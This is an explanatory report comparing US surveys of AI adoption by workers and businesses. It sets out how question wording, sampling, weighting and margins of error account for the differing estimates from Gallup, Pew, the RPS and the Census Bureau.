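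The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that asking businesses about a broader range of uses raised the Census Bureau's estimate of AI use. The technology named in the question did not change.

A proper test would need at least three versions of the question that differ only in whether they say "AI", "generative AI" or "chatbots". It would also have to vary the definition and the examples separately from the name, because a higher figure for "generative AI" might otherwise come from the mention of ChatGPT. Repeating each version with both a yes-or-no answer and a frequency scale would show whether the name mainly affects occasional users' answers, as the daily figures suggest.

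Such a test wouldn't need an unusually large survey. A survey needs about 1,550 workers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions at the usual 95% confidence level. The RPS reaches about 3,500 workers per quarter, enough for two versions, and Gallup's February sample of 23,717 would have been enough for 15. If all respondents then went through the same list of specific products and features, whatever their first answer, the results would also show how many of those who said no were in fact using the technology.

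## How much of people's work is done with AI?

Two large surveys in late summer 2025 seemed to disagree about how many US workers use AI. In August, Gallup found that 45% of employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, according to *AI use grows across U.S. workplaces* (2025), a local news report. Based on a survey in early September, Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* put the figure at 21%, less than half of Gallup's.

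Gallup asked how often people use AI, while Pew asked how much of their work is done with it. A payroll clerk who has a chatbot polish one email every morning would count as a daily user in Gallup's survey, even though AI does hardly any of her work. Both organizations asked about AI in general, so differences in what they called the technology can't explain the gap between their results.

### Pew's table, counted two ways

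Pew Research Center's figures cover 5,010 workers who had one job or a main job. Pew first asked them how much they had heard or read about AI in the workplace, then asked those who had heard at least a little, "how much of your work is done with AI?" It did not ask the other 12% the second question.

| Answer | Share of workers | Counts toward Pew's 21% | Counts in a broader recount |
|---|---|---|---|
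| All or most | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Some | 19% | Yes | Yes |
| Not much | 27% | No | Yes |
| None | 38% | No | No |
| Not sure | 3% | No | No |
| Had heard nothing about AI at work | 12% | No | No |
| **Total counted as users** | | **21%** | **48%** |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Pew's article accurately reports that 21% of workers do at least some of their work with AI. But its headline describes this as the share who "use AI in their job", which treats everyone who answered "not much" as a non-user. Including them raises the share to about 48%, three points above Gallup's figure.

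Some people who answered "not much" may not use AI at all, since the phrase is often a polite way of saying no. Pew had also told respondents that both employers and workers can use AI, so a warehouse worker whose employer schedules shifts with it might have answered "not much" without using it herself. Pew's article groups these people with those who answered "none" or had heard nothing about AI use at work, and describes them all as people who "don't currently use AI at work". But in an earlier article, Pew Research Center (2025) described the equivalent group as "not using it much now".

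In Pew's survey, people who never use AI could choose "none", and 38% of workers did. That suggests most of those who chose "not much" use it a little. About nine in ten of them would have to use AI for Pew's total share of AI users to match Gallup's 45%. If only half did, Pew's total would be about 35%.

The same recount of Pew's October 2024 survey gives 40%. Gallup's figure didn't reach 40% until the second quarter of 2025, so it was probably lower in October 2024, perhaps around 35%. Some of the difference may come from people who use AI once a year or less. Gallup doesn't count them as users, but they could easily have answered "not much" in Pew's survey. Others who gave that answer may not use AI at all, and Pew's survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

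The recount therefore shows that the two surveys can both be right, but it doesn't give a second estimate of how many workers use AI. That would require asking the same people both questions. Pew's 21% is close to the 23% of employees who used AI at least a few times a week in Gallup's August survey, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who used a chatbot for five minutes three times a week would be a frequent user without doing "some" of their work with AI.

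Pew doesn't appear to have published newer results for this question as of early December 2026. Its 38% from February 2026 comes from a different question, the one about chatbots, so the difference between 21% and 38% doesn't measure growth.

### How many working hours involve generative AI?

Words like "some" and "not much" mean different things to different people. The RPS instead asks about days and hours. Nordqvist reports that in May 2026, workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours, and that it saved them time equal to 2.2% of work hours.

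Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, use survey answers to estimate the share of work hours assisted by generative AI. People who used it for their job last week say whether they did so on one workday, more than one, or every workday. They also say how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Each pair of answers gives a lowest and a highest possible number of hours, and the researchers use the midpoint. Everyone else counts as zero hours.

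Someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used generative AI on "more than one" of them, for 15 minutes to an hour on each of those days, could have used it for as little as half an hour (two days at 15 minutes) or as much as four hours (four days at an hour). The midpoint is 2.25 hours, or about 6% of the week. The true figure could be less than a quarter of that or almost twice as much. Such errors partly cancel out across thousands of people, but if most people's true hours are near the bottom of their range, the 6.3% is too high.

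The 6.3% is the share of workers' time spent "actively" using generative AI. If a programmer sets an AI agent to work and spends the next two hours in meetings, only the minutes spent instructing it and checking the result should count. The share of workers' output that depends on generative AI could therefore be larger.

About 39% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. If they worked average hours, they spent about 16% of their work time using it, or more than six hours in a 40-hour week. The share of work hours assisted by generative AI has risen, and the increase seems to come mostly from new users. Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours of use among people who use it for work have been flat since November 2024. The FRED Blog, however, interprets the rising share as a sign that existing users are relying on it more heavily.

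The estimate of time saved in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) is based on a harder question, which asks people who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users again count as zero.

Averaged over all workers, a time saving of 2.2% is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. Since workers use generative AI for 6.3% of their work hours, this suggests that an hour of work with it would have taken about an hour and 20 minutes without it.

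That is a modest gain, and it is based on people's guesses about how long their week's work would have taken without AI. People who enjoy using a chatbot may overestimate how much time it saves. The lowest possible answer is a small saving, so people who lost time correcting a chatbot's mistakes can't report the loss. People who saved five hours also give the same answer as people who saved 20, which could make the estimate too low.

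AI use also differs between occupations. Generative AI assisted 8.4% of work hours in business and financial jobs in the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter, it saved managers about 3.5% of their hours, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* series for management occupations, compared with 2.2% for all workers. Figures for single occupational groups are noisy, though. The share of assisted hours in business and finance fell from 4.7% in late 2024 to 2.4% a quarter later, then rose to 5.2%, and work habits are unlikely to have changed that much in six months.

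### Many occupations, but rarely most workers

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* suggests that generative AI's 6.3% share of work hours comes mostly from many occupations using it a little, rather than from a few using it constantly. The paper is based on answers from nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds of the RPS, from August 2025 to May 2026.

The survey identified each person's occupation, then listed the ten most important tasks for that occupation according to O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department. Respondents selected the tasks they perform (4.7 on average), and those who use generative AI at work then chose which of those tasks it regularly helps with.

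Bick and colleagues call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers use generative AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. The paper weights occupations by their number of workers. Adoption exceeds 70% in 16% of occupations, including software developers and chief executives, both at about 80%. Receptionists, at 8%, and animal caretakers, at 5%, are at the low end.

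Rates for individual tasks are lower still. In fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the workers who do the task use generative AI for it. The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. No one reported using it to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients. So even in occupations where almost everyone uses generative AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

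Taking the middle of each band on the paper's chart of task rates gives a rough estimate that generative AI regularly helped with 20% of the tasks that workers said they perform. That is about half the share of workers who used it for their job in those months, but three times the share of work hours spent using it. The share of tasks can be this much higher than the share of hours because a task counts in full even if generative AI helps with only a small part of it.

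Some results for single occupations look odd. The paper reports that 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use generative AI at work. It includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a result near 50% from a sample that small has a margin of error of about 22 points. The broad pattern across occupations is therefore much more reliable than any one occupation's rank.

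A worker's occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in whether they use generative AI. The task itself explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses it for that task. Accounting for the fact that some people use it for more tasks than others raises this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education add very little. So one person may use generative AI for much of their job while another with the same duties doesn't use it at all.

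The economists think experience is part of the reason. Among people who use generative AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. But the economists acknowledge that early adopters may have been keener from the start.

AI companies' records of conversations can't replace such a survey, because they exclude people who don't use AI and rarely show the user's occupation. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in one dataset fall under "edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. For most people, editing is a step in a larger task, such as preparing a report.

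### A few workers save most of the time

Time savings vary even more among workers than use does. In a summer 2026 survey by Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University, 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours that workers said AI saved them.

Of every 100 workers in that survey, 55 use AI for work less than once a month or not at all. Another 12 use it at least monthly but don't report saving an hour or more a week. About 24 report saving between one and eight hours a week, and nine report saving eight hours or more.

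Among workers with graduate degrees, 59% say AI saves them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those with only a high school education. The share varies more by industry, from 74% in information and technology to 20% in hospitality and services. When the researchers valued each saved hour according to household income, they found that 10% of workers receive 68% of the benefit.

These answers imply that AI saves more time than the RPS estimates. If the top 8% each save at least eight hours a week and account for half of the total, AI saves at least 1.3 hours per worker per week, compared with about 52 minutes in the RPS. One likely reason is that the highest answer in the RPS is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves eight hours is counted the same as someone who saves five. The Northeastern survey also ran later and asked about AI in general, which would tend to raise its figure.

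But because the total depends so heavily on a few people, a few exaggerated answers could inflate it. Eight hours saved per week is a full workday. Some programmers and analysts may well save that much, but others may have guessed high or answered carelessly, and the respondents were online volunteers. If a quarter of the top 8% actually saved nothing, the total would fall by about an eighth.

The Census Bureau's household survey also asked about time savings. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that about a third of workers who use AI say it cuts the time for a given assignment by one to two hours. This can't be converted to a share of the working week without knowing how many such assignments people have. Saving two hours on a monthly report would save little more than 1% of a full-time worker's hours, while saving two hours on a daily task would save a quarter.

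### What "half of workers" means in hours

In a workplace of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week and match the RPS averages for May 2026, about 45 people use generative AI for their job, and 39 used it last week. About 250 of the group's 4,000 working hours that week involved generative AI. Without it, the same work would have taken about 87 more hours, roughly what two full-time employees work in a week. Whether the employer gets more work done depends on how people use the time saved, which the RPS doesn't measure.

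Gallup's 50% is an even weaker guide to hours, because it counts someone who uses AI four times a year the same as someone who uses it all day. Even if the 12% of employees assumed earlier to use AI only a few times a year each spent four full working days on it, that would be only about 0.2% of all work hours.

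## Who was asked, and how were they chosen?

The survey teams could have got different results even with identical questions, because they asked different people. Gallup surveys only people who work for organizations, which leaves out most of the self-employed. The RPS leaves out everyone over 64, and both it and Northeastern's survey rely on volunteers. These differences matter less than they might seem to. The RPS's age limit makes the gap between its 43% and Gallup's 50% harder to explain.

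### How the survey teams found their respondents

Gallup uses a probability panel, a standing group of people it recruited by random selection. For its workplace surveys, it asks panel members aged 18 and over who work full or part time for an organization to fill in a web questionnaire without an interviewer. Some groups respond less often than others, so Gallup gives their answers more weight to make the sample match the Current Population Survey on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.

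Gallup takes these targets from figures for all US adults, including people without jobs. If it weighted employees alone to match all adults, workers over 64 would count for far too much and lower its estimate of AI use. Pollsters can avoid this by weighting everyone they survey and then selecting the employees. Gallup's description fits either method.

Pew also has a probability panel. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain that Pew writes to random addresses from a Postal Service list and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. In February 2026 it invited 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 of them (87%) responded. But that rate covers only people who had joined the panel and stayed in it. The response rate is 3% when people who refused to join or dropped out are also counted.

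The Census Bureau drew a new sample for its March survey, HTOPS. According to its *OMB Information Collection Request*, the bureau planned to contact about 135,645 addresses from its master list of US housing and expected 10% to respond, based on recent rounds. The bureau's *New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) confirms the sample size but doesn't give the actual response rate. The expected 10% is best compared with Pew's 3%, since both rates count people who ignored the first letter.

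The RPS draws on a Qualtrics panel of about 15 million people, which Bick and colleagues acknowledge is "not a random sample". Qualtrics fills quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income. It drops people who finish in less than half the typical time or won't promise to give their best answers, then removes about another 10% of responses as suspicious. Bick and colleagues weight the remaining responses to match the Current Population Survey, including on occupation.

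They also checked the 2024 samples against characteristics they hadn't used for quotas or weights. Weekly earnings matched official figures closely. College majors matched less well, and graduates in computing, mathematics and statistics were the most overrepresented. These graduates probably use AI more than most people, so the RPS figure could be slightly too high.

Northeastern's volunteers came from PureSpectrum, an online survey marketplace. Lazer and colleagues set quotas for age, gender and race within each state, then weighted the answers by education and whether people lived in urban, suburban or rural areas.

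| Survey | How people were chosen | Workers covered | Response rate | Workers in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | 18 and over, working for organizations | not stated | 23,717 |
| Pew, February 2026 | Randomly recruited panel | 18 and over, working for pay | 87% of panel members invited, 3% overall | 3,038 |
| HTOPS, March 2026 | New random sample of addresses | 18 and over | 10% expected | not stated |
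| RPS, quarterly | Volunteers, with quotas | 18–64, employed | not applicable | about 3,500 |
| Northeastern, summer 2026 | Volunteers, with quotas | 18 and over, including self-employed and gig workers | not applicable | 20,275 |

### How much could chance explain?

A margin of error shows how far a result is likely to be from the true figure purely because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. For Gallup's 23,717 employees, that is ±0.64 percentage points.

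The Common Sense reports a larger margin, ±0.9 points. Kemp's article for Gallup gives no margin, but the figure is plausible, since the news outlet KSL gives ±1 point for Gallup's previous survey, which had 22,368 respondents.

Weighting probably explains most of the difference. When some people's answers count for much more than others', the result depends heavily on a few respondents, as it would in a smaller sample. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) measures this with the Kish effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose eight of ten respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other two a weight of 3. The weights sum to 10 and their squares to 20, so the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 20, or five people.

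Gallup's effective sample size falls by about as much. Its margin of ±0.9 points is what a simple random sample of about 11,900 people would give, half the number Gallup surveyed. Pew's margin of ±1.6 points for all 5,119 respondents is what a simple random sample about 73% as large would give. If the same ratio holds for the 3,038 workers, the margin on Pew's 38% is about ±2 points.

The margin of error for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Gallup and Pew, it is about 2.2 points, less than a fifth of the 12-point gap between them. The RPS has no true margin of error because its respondents are volunteers. If it were a random sample, and weighting halved its effective size too, its margin would be about ±2.3 points. The combined margin with Gallup would then be 2.5 points, compared with a gap of about seven points.

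Chance therefore can't explain either gap. A large sample can still give an inaccurate result. By the same formula, Northeastern's sample of 20,275 workers would have a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, but if people who volunteer for surveys use AI more than other workers do, adding another 20,000 volunteers wouldn't correct the overestimate.

### Workers over 64 and the self-employed

Brookings reports that people of retirement age use AI less, so the RPS's age limit should raise its figure. If workers over 64 make up 7% of all workers, as assumed earlier, and are half as likely as younger workers to use generative AI, including them would lower the RPS's 43.4% to 41.9%. The figure would be 40.4% if none of them used it and 47.4% if all of them did, which is still below Gallup's 50%.

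A better comparison would leave workers over 64 out of both surveys. On the same assumptions, Gallup's figure would rise to about 52%, and the gap with the RPS would grow from about seven points to more than eight.

The true effect may be smaller, because AI use seems to fall only gradually with age. In HTOPS, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 34% of workers aged 18 to 49 had used AI for writing at work, compared with 29% of those aged 50 and over. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in using it to search for information. The older group includes many people in their fifties, though, so the drop after 64 could be steeper.

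Makridis' analysis of Gallup's panel leaves out workers over 65, which should raise its estimate of total AI use, but the estimate is about two points lower than Gallup's. Some other difference in the sample or the weighting must have outweighed the effect of age.

It is less clear whether leaving out the self-employed makes Gallup's figure too high or too low. The self-employed include consultants and designers, who may use AI all day, and house cleaners and taxi drivers, who may have little use for it. They have no employer to pay for AI tools or encourage their use, but also none to forbid them.

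If one worker in ten is self-employed and 70% of them use AI, including them would raise Gallup's 50% to 52%. If 30% do, the figure would fall to 48%, and if none do, it would fall to 45%, still above the RPS's 43%. Northeastern's survey includes both employees and the self-employed, so its researchers could check which group uses AI more.

### Errors that a margin of error leaves out

Margins of error don't account for differences between people who respond and people who don't. Weighting helps only with differences in the characteristics the pollster uses, such as age or education. If 45-year-old nurses who answer online surveys like trying new software more than nurses of the same age and education who don't answer, weighting by those characteristics can't correct for it.

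This error equals the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the difference in AI use between them and those who do. Suppose that, after weighting, AI use is 5 percentage points higher among respondents than among people who didn't respond. With Pew's overall response rate of 3%, its result would be 4.9 points too high (0.97 × 5). With the 10% response rate the Census Bureau expected, the error would be 4.5 points. A response rate three times as high reduces the error only slightly unless it also brings in people who are less like the usual respondents.

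All these surveys collect most of their answers online, so they probably all overestimate AI use somewhat. A shared error would largely cancel out when we compare the surveys, but the true share of employees who meet Gallup's definition of a user could still be below half.

Pew and the Census Bureau let people without internet access respond by phone. Pew interviewed 189 of its 5,119 respondents by phone, or just under 4%. If Gallup missed a similar share of employees and none of them used AI, its figure would be about two percentage points too high. The real effect is probably smaller, since many offline people are retired.

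The RPS reports a lower figure than Gallup, even though its volunteers regularly take online surveys and might be expected to use AI more than most people. Higher AI use among volunteers therefore can't explain the gap. Before weighting, the 2024 RPS samples had too many unemployed people and people with low household incomes, which could make the estimate too low if the weights don't fully correct for it.

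Repeated questioning can also change people's answers. Makridis uses data from more than 30,000 employees surveyed between 2023 and early 2026, and a single Gallup survey now includes almost 24,000, so many panel members have probably answered the AI question several times. Being asked about AI every few months could prompt someone to try it, or to notice that a program they already use contains it. Others may learn that answering "never" shortens the questionnaire.

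For HTOPS, the Census Bureau surveyed the same people repeatedly throughout 2025 but switched to separate samples in March 2026, according to its *Household Pulse Survey*. Daily use was 13% in both the new sample and Gallup's panel, so repeated questioning probably hasn't distorted that figure much. It could still affect answers about occasional use.

Some people may also hide their AI use if their company bans chatbots, or exaggerate it if their manager keeps praising AI. Lazer and colleagues describe another possible reason to hide it, which is to avoid being given more work. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

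Answering a web form in private should reduce this pressure, but these results don't show how much remains. Errors in what people report can easily be larger than the margin of error. In the RPS, changing the order of two questions made a difference of five or six points.

### Epoch AI's half of a smaller group

In March 2026, a month after Gallup's survey, Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults. The headline of Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reads "half of employed AI users now use it for work". That is half of the workers who already use AI, not half of all workers as in Gallup's result, though the two findings are easy to confuse.

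But Epoch AI's denominator leaves out everyone who hadn't used an AI service in the past week. Ipsos (2026) lists 719 employed people who had. Of these, 26% used it mostly for work and 25% about equally for work and personal purposes, which makes 51%. Another 46% used it mostly for personal purposes. (To confuse matters further, half of all *adults* in the same survey had used an AI service in the past week, for any purpose.)

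Converting the 51% to a share of all workers requires the number of employed people in the sample. The March results don't give it, but a later survey from the same panel allows an estimate. In July, Ipsos (2026) found that 1,106 of 1,747 adults, or 63%, were employed. If the share was the same in March, about 1,280 of the 2,021 respondents had jobs. The conversion then takes two steps:

- 719 of 1,280 is 56%, the share of workers who had used an AI service in the past week for any purpose.
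- 51% of that 56% is about 29%, the share of workers who had used one at least as much for work as for personal purposes.

Epoch AI's "half" therefore becomes about three in ten workers, or 27% to 30% if between 60% and 66% of the March sample had jobs. The estimate is rough because it uses unweighted respondent counts.

The 29% is also too low as an estimate of everyone who used AI for work that week. Someone who spent an hour planning a holiday with ChatGPT and five minutes on a work email would have chosen "mostly for personal stuff" and been left out. The survey shows that there are such people. Among all employed AI users, 20% said an AI service now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves. The figure was 27% among the half who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, but that group accounts for only about 14 of the 20 points. The other six must come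 from the remaining users, about one in eight of whom said AI had taken over part of their job.

So the share of workers who used an AI service for work that week was probably between 29% and 56%, which includes the Census Bureau's 38% for the same month.

The July question makes the comparison easier. Epoch AI reports that 469 of 1,103 employed respondents, or 43% before weighting, had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. That is close to the RPS's second-quarter figure of 39% for use in the last week (its figure for any use was 45%). Because "at least partly" also counts people whose use was mostly personal, the rise from 29% in March doesn't mean that use at work grew by half in four months.

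## Why does the Census Bureau find that only about one in five businesses use AI?

The surveys compared so far asked people about their own work. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks businesses, and a much smaller share of them report using AI. The rate was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. It had reached 25.0% by the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

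The rate is low mainly because the bureau counts every business once, whatever its size, and most American businesses are tiny. About 57% have fewer than five employees, according to Allen. The survey's wording also matters a great deal. Until November 2025 the bureau asked a narrower question, and only about 10% of businesses said yes.

### One answer for the whole business

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire about once every 12 weeks for a year. Participation is voluntary. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) estimates that the questionnaire takes about nine minutes. At the end of 2025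 the bureau received about 20,000 responses per round, or one from every ten businesses it contacted.

The sample includes only businesses with employees, so it leaves out self-employed people who work alone. It also leaves out farms, public administration, religious organizations and a few other groups. A company with branches in several states counts once in the national figure.

For a sample of 20,000, the margin of error due to chance is only about half a percentage point, or slightly more after weighting. A bigger concern is that nine in ten businesses don't respond. The bureau adjusts its weights for state, sector and size, but as in the surveys of workers, weighting can't correct for other differences between businesses that respond and those that don't.

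The size adjustment also uses only three groups, and the top one includes every business with 20 or more employees, from a restaurant with 25 to a bank with 50,000. This hardly affects the overall rate, because large businesses are rare, but it makes estimates about large employers less certain.

Each survey response covers a whole business. The U.S. Census Bureau tells recipients in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* to answer for the business named in the letter or email. The owner of a four-person shop probably knows whether anyone there used AI in the last two weeks, but the person who opens the email at a company with 3,000 employees may know only about their own department.

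Respondents can answer "do not know", and Allen reports that 10% to 11% did so in late 2025. The bureau includes these businesses in the total when it calculates the rate. Leaving them out would have raised that winter's rate from 18% to about 20%. Even if all of them had used AI, the rate would have been no more than 29%.

The rate is also lower because it counts only businesses that used AI in the previous two weeks. If one in five businesses that use AI had not used it in that period, removing the time limit would raise the rate from 20% to 25%.

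### From "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions"

The bureau first asked businesses about AI in September 2023, and 3.7% said they used it (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). It asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The bureau chose this wording to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails.

The old question also excluded a lot of ordinary business use. A furniture maker that used AI only to write product descriptions would have had to answer no if it read the question literally, because it was using AI for marketing and not to make furniture.

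On November 17, 2025, the bureau reworded its survey question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%, and several details suggest that the new wording caused nearly all of the increase.

First, businesses from the same sample answered both versions, because the bureau drew that sample in July 2025 and kept it until July 2026.

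The two versions were about two months apart because a government shutdown stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13. Some businesses will have started using AI during that gap, but at the earlier pace of growth they would account for less than one of the seven points. Allen reports that the rate rose 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point per month.

The bureau also added a long set of extra questions about AI on the day it changed the wording, but these do not appear to have raised the rate by making respondents more alert to AI. The first panel to answer the new question gave a rate of 17.3%. When the same panel answered again 12 weeks later, after the extra questions had ended in February 2026, the rate was 17.5%.

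The increase also varied by industry, as the wording would predict. In manufacturing, the rate rose 7.5 points, or 159%, from just under 5% to about 12%. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it rose 10.6 points but only 47%, from about 23% to 33%. The old question already covered much of a law firm's AI use, because drafting a contract is producing a service, but it didn't cover a factory's use of AI in the office.

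Businesses seem to have answered the new question fairly consistently since then. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a July 2026 working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares businesses' expectations with their later use of AI. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were.

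### A second change of wording in October 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the order left existing legal definitions unchanged, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. The Census Bureau has used the new term since its October 19 collection, so its latest readings come from yet another version of the question.

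The new question, which Willison (2026) quotes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, is about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in parentheses that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The bureau also replaced the examples, which had mostly been names of technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new examples are business tasks, such as creating marketing material, forecasting sales or answering customers with a virtual agent.

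| Wording | Surveys | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to autumn 2025 | 3.7% at first, about 10% at the end |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% at first, 24.6% at the end |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | Since October 19, 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The share of businesses answering yes barely moved this time. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that "do not know" answers have risen to 13.9%, and that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name.

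The name "Super Intelligence" could plausibly have led some businesses to report no AI use, since a shop owner could easily think it means something grander than ChatGPT. The new examples may have had the opposite effect by reminding other businesses of AI tools they use. The bureau changed the name and the examples together, so the two effects can't be separated. Either could have been large even though the total stayed stable, because they may have offset each other.

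### What European firms suggest about the missing use

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI adoption in Europe and the United States, argues that even the broader question may miss a lot of AI use. Three of its five authors run the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS).

In an article for the St. Louis Fed, the economists point out that Americans use AI on the job more than Europeans do in surveys of workers, while European adoption looks higher in surveys of firms. Both could be true, but the economists think the difference comes mostly from the questions the surveys ask.

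Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Firms see a list of eight AI technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organizing business processes, 23% for accounting and 21% for production.

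So few European firms use AI in production that the share using it for any purpose is on average five times as high. In early 2025, about 7% of US businesses said they used AI in producing goods or services, compared with about 4% in the EU. The economists apply the European ratio to the US figure and predict that 34% of US businesses used AI for some purpose.

When the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI for any purpose, 17% said they did, half the predicted 34%. That prediction was for early 2025. By October, the share of US businesses using AI for production had risen to 10%, which would raise the prediction to 45% and make the shortfall larger.

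The economists consider two possible reasons for the shortfall. One is that the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which would matter if those firms rarely used AI. But they find that leaving the same firms out of the US survey makes little difference.

The economists find the other reason more convincing, which is that the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples, while European firms are asked about each of eight technologies. Such a list can remind firms of uses they would overlook when answering a general question, much like the task checklist in the bureau's household survey. They add that both of the bureau's special sets of AI questions, which covered more technologies or more business functions, found higher adoption than its standard question did.

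A third reason is probably that US businesses didn't interpret the old question as narrowly as it was worded. If they had taken it literally, the 10% who said yes would have been the businesses using AI in production, and they would make up almost 60% of the 17% that use it for anything. But when the bureau asked AI-using businesses about separate functions, production was among the least common. Many businesses that used AI in sales or IT must therefore have said yes to the old question.

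Multiplying the US figure by five, based on the European ratio of five to one, gives too high a result because the European survey measures production more strictly. It gives firms a list of purposes, so a firm can tick "marketing" and leave "production" blank. US businesses had only one question to answer, and a business that used AI in marketing could have taken "producing goods or services" to mean everything it does.

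The change of wording shows directly that the old rate was about seven points too low. The prediction of 34% or 45% is much weaker evidence that the new rate is still 17 or 28 points too low.

### What businesses do with AI

The extra questions the bureau added in November 2025 were an AI supplement to the survey. All six panels had received it by February 8, 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau working paper that gave the 18% and 32% rates, analyzes the results.

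The supplement covered 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research. Of the businesses that use AI, 57% use it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Every business that uses AI counts equally toward the 18%, whether it uses AI in one function or all 15.

The bureau also asked whether workers use AI in their tasks, and more businesses, 23%, said yes. So at least 5% of businesses have workers who use AI but reported no use of it in any business function. The true share must be higher, because the paper also found businesses that use AI in a function but have no workers using it for tasks. These businesses might, for example, use a program that sets prices automatically.

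A business can report that its staff work with AI but that it doesn't use AI in any function. Some respondents probably see a chatbot that an employee chose to use as the employee's own tool, and count only AI that the business has bought or introduced. The details of the question may also have reminded them of AI use they had forgotten. Either way, the bureau's standard question misses some AI use that the respondent knows about. Counting businesses with either kind of use would give more than 23%, and at most 41% if the two groups didn't overlap. They must overlap a good deal, so a figure near the lower end is much more likely.

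Workers, too, mostly use AI for only a few tasks. Among businesses whose workers use generative AI, 85% say workers use it to write or edit, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyze documents. About two-thirds of these businesses use it for three tasks or fewer.

Few businesses report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the supplement, 2.3% reported an increase because of AI over the previous six months, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when only about 5% of businesses used AI.

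### Counting businesses and counting jobs

Adoption differs greatly by industry. In the spring of 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Adoption also rises with business size, which is why the employment-weighted rate is higher than the firm-weighted one.

According to the bureau's article, 37% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and under 20% of those with four or fewer. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment, according to Allen's note.

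Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of both rates. The bureau's article has no figures for the middle groups, so the table uses assumed rates of 19% for all businesses with fewer than 50 employees and 26% for those with 50 to 99. The last two columns show each group's rate of AI use multiplied by its share of firms or of employment.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Use AI | Points added, firm-weighted | Points added, employment-weighted |
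|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 19% (assumed) | 18.1 | 5.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 26% (assumed) | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| **All** | **100%** | **100%** | | **about 20** | **about 31** |

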